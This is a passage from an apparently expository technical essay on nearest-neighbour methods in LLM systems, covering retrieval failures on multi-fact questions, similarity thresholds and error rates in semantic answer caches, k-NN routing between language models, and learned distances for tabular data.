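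Nearest neighbours can also fail when a question combines facts stored in separate passages. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and had a guest role in *Twin Peaks*. The store contained both facts, but no single context matched the whole question, so the neighbours contained the names of *Stargate* actors whether or not they had appeared in *Twin Peaks*.

Geng and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with stores that included the test questions and their answers. The score rose from 25.14 to 49.85 on HotpotQA, and from 55.80 to 95.60 on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. Better retrieval would therefore help a great deal. Not all the remaining errors on HotpotQA are failures to reason, because other neighbours or the model's own prediction can still outweigh a correct neighbour.

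### Answer caches

An answer cache, or semantic cache, reuses old replies to avoid running a language model on every question. It computes an embedding of each new question and finds the stored question with the most similar embedding. If the similarity is above a threshold, the cache returns the stored reply. Otherwise, the language model generates a new one. For example, the cache can answer "What is the capital of Canada?" with the stored reply to "Which city is Canada's capital?"

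This is 1-NN with an option to decline, as in Alhazen's account. Ranking the stored questions correctly is no longer enough, because a single threshold works only if a similarity of 0.9 means the same thing for every question.

In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through such a cache. Reuse counted as correct if the benchmark put both questions in the same group. The figures are percentages of all requests.

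| Similarity threshold | Chat: reused | Chat: wrongly reused | Search: reused | Search: wrongly reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 85.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

By these labels, at a threshold of 0.80, 40 per cent of the replies the cache reused for searches were wrong. At 0.99, 13 per cent were still wrong, and the cache passed almost nine in ten searches to the language model.

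### One threshold or many

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) found in *vCache* that similarity scores for correct and incorrect reuse of stored answers overlap heavily, and that the best threshold varies widely between stored questions. A question about Canada's capital has few close neighbours with different answers, so a loose threshold may be safe. "How do I cancel my subscription" needs a strict threshold because "How do I pause my subscription" is very similar but has a different answer. In terms of the Lipschitz condition, answers change faster with distance in some regions than in others.

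Their cache, vCache, therefore learns a separate curve for each stored question to estimate the probability p that reusing its reply is correct at a given similarity. Reuse is wrong with probability 1 − p, so if the user allows an error rate of δ, the cache may reuse the reply with probability at most δ/(1 − p). With δ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, it reuses the reply one time in five. To allow for uncertainty, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of p.

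On the chat prompts, a single threshold of 0.99 reused 37 per cent of replies with an error rate of 2.5 per cent. A simpler version of the full method, which learned a threshold for each question but gave no guarantee, reused 70 per cent with an error rate of 2.6 per cent. The full method, with δ = 0.05, reused 54 per cent with an error rate of 2.0 per cent. All three used the same embeddings, so the improvement came from better use of the same distances.

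Xin and Abouelseoud could not reproduce this much reuse. Their copy of vCache stayed well below the permitted error rate, but with δ = 0.05 it reused only 3.4 per cent of the chat replies. Each stored question needs several observations before the cache can reuse its reply, and paraphrases spread those observations over many entries. The published vCache algorithm stores a new question only when the old reply was wrong, which would concentrate the observations on fewer entries. Xin and Abouelseoud describe storing every request, which may explain part of the difference.

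Training an embedding for caches does not remove the problem. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, tested nine embedding models on 74,265 pairs of sentences. They averaged the share of correct replies over all possible rates of reuse, a measure on which a perfect system would score about 0.81. The best model, which was trained for caching, scored 0.445, and the general-purpose models scored between 0.35 and 0.38. The score depends only on the order of the similarities across all queries, so rescaling them cannot change it. The measure counts a reply as wrong if it came from any stored sentence other than the query's designated partner, even if that sentence is also a paraphrase of the query. Several of the researchers work for Redis, which sells caching software.

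Conversations are harder still, because "Yes, that's right" calls for different replies depending on what came before. In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) embedded the history together with the request and asked a language model whether each reused reply was acceptable. On five collections of conversations, distance ranked an acceptable reuse ahead of an unacceptable one only 62 to 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A model trained on such judgements did 6 to 20 percentage points better.

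Atalar and colleagues also note that replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" hardly changes a request's embedding but can make the stored reply wrong. Their system therefore extracts key facts such as the city and treats requests with different facts as infinitely far apart. They assume the Lipschitz condition, that the risk of a wrong reply changes slowly with distance, only among requests with the same key facts. This excludes the cases most likely to violate it.

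Another remedy is to have a second model check each doubtful match. Xin and Abouelseoud calculated that a perfect checker would raise reuse of stored replies by 21 percentage points on chat prompts and 28 on searches, at the same error rate. A ready-made checker that read the new question together with the stored reply gained at most about 3 points on chat prompts and did worse than a plain threshold on searches. After training on examples from each collection, it gained up to 6.9 points on chat prompts and 2.3 on searches. But on several years of messages to a telecoms company, training made the checker worse, because the share of reusable replies had risen from 1 to 5 per cent between the training and test periods.

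### Where a wrong reply comes from

A wrong reply can come from the threshold or the stored questions as well as from the distance. The software news site InfoQ published an account of a bank's question-answering cache in which both had a large effect. The test used 1,000 rewordings of 100 common banking questions. With one embedding model and a threshold of 0.7, the cache answered 99.9 per cent of queries from storage, and 99 per cent of its replies were wrong.

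These figures imply that the cache, which started empty, stored only the first question and used its reply for the other 999. Nine of those replies were right, which matches the nine other rewordings of that question. Almost any embedding would fail under these conditions. The same model's error rate then fell in three stages:

| Change | Wrong replies, per cent of queries |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.7, cache initially empty | 99.0 |
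| Threshold raised to 0.93 | 14.1 |
| Cache filled beforehand with the 100 questions and 300 similar but different ones | 5.8 |
| Vague, very short and misspelled queries kept out of the cache | 3.8 |

Filling the cache without changing the embedding also raised reuse from 64 to 80 per cent, because more queries now had a suitable neighbour. The first assumption to fail here was that the data were dense. Some of the remaining errors, such as matching "How do I buy stocks after hours?" with "How do I buy stocks", do suggest a problem with the embedding.

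The stored replies can be wrong too. vCache's guarantee limits how often a reused reply differs from what the language model would have written, not how often it is false. *Many Steps into One* (2026) ran a similar cache on tasks where the language model was right only 8 to 38 per cent of the time, and found that 62 to 92 per cent of reused answers were false, errors that even a perfect distance would not have prevented.

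Errors in the test labels can make a cache look worse than it is. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check a sample of the reuses without seeing the labels. They estimate that more than 80 per cent of the reuses labelled wrong above a similarity of 0.97 were acceptable. One such pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". Between 0.80 and 0.97, the labels had mistakes in both directions. Applying their estimated rates of label error to the results at a threshold of 0.80 lowers wrong reuse from 11.4 to about 7 per cent on chat prompts and from 34.3 to about 22 per cent on searches. These corrections are rough, because several of the rates come from only 25 requests each.

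Published cases are also a selected group, because a team that fixed its cache, as the bank's did, has more reason to write about it than a team whose cache worked at once or never worked. The rates above therefore describe particular collections and settings, and give little evidence of how often caches fail in general use.

### Choosing which language model should answer

Companies that offer several language models can save money by sending each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly. A k-NN router stores past questions with a record of which models got them right. For a new question, it finds the most similar stored questions and estimates each model's chance of success from that model's record on them. *RouterBench* (2024) tried 5, 10 and 40 neighbours with cosine similarity, and 40 worked best.

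*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) matched or outperformed more complex routers at choosing which language model should answer a question. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared k-NN with 11 other routers and found it among the leading methods on every benchmark. Across five benchmarks, the trained routers improved by at most 0.006 on k-NN's rate of ranking a model that answers correctly above one that does not, and they had no clear advantage on hard questions.

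Routing suits k-NN because the label is a model's chance of success, which probably depends mostly on the subject and type of question. "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" need different replies, but a model that can answer one can probably answer the other. The labels therefore change slowly with distance, so averaging over many neighbours can reduce the noise. If a model succeeds on 75 per cent of similar questions, an estimate from 40 neighbours is typically off by about 7 percentage points, while one from 5 neighbours is off by about 19.

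*The Routing Plateau* compared the routers on fixed embeddings, so if these omit what makes a question difficult, every method lacks that information. The close results therefore do not show that the embeddings contain everything a router needs.

### Tables of data

Tables mix columns with different units and importance, such as a customer's age, income and postcode. As in the melon example, changing only a column's unit can change the nearest neighbour. Decision-tree methods avoid this because they split the data on one column at a time, and changing a column's unit does not change the possible splits.

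*Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024) updates neighbourhood components analysis, which learns a distance from labels. The original method compares every example with every other, which takes about ten billion comparisons per pass for a table of 100,000 rows. The updated method, ModernNCA, adds deep learning techniques and takes less time to train. It often outperformed tree-based methods and other neural networks, both in classification and in predicting numbers.

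Here the distance is learned from the labels, because the raw columns don't provide one that fits the task. This is easier with tables than with text because a column has the same meaning in every row, so a weight learned for income on one set of customers applies directly to the next customer. The method still needs enough labelled rows to learn the distance, and customers similar enough to the new one for their labels to be used to classify it.
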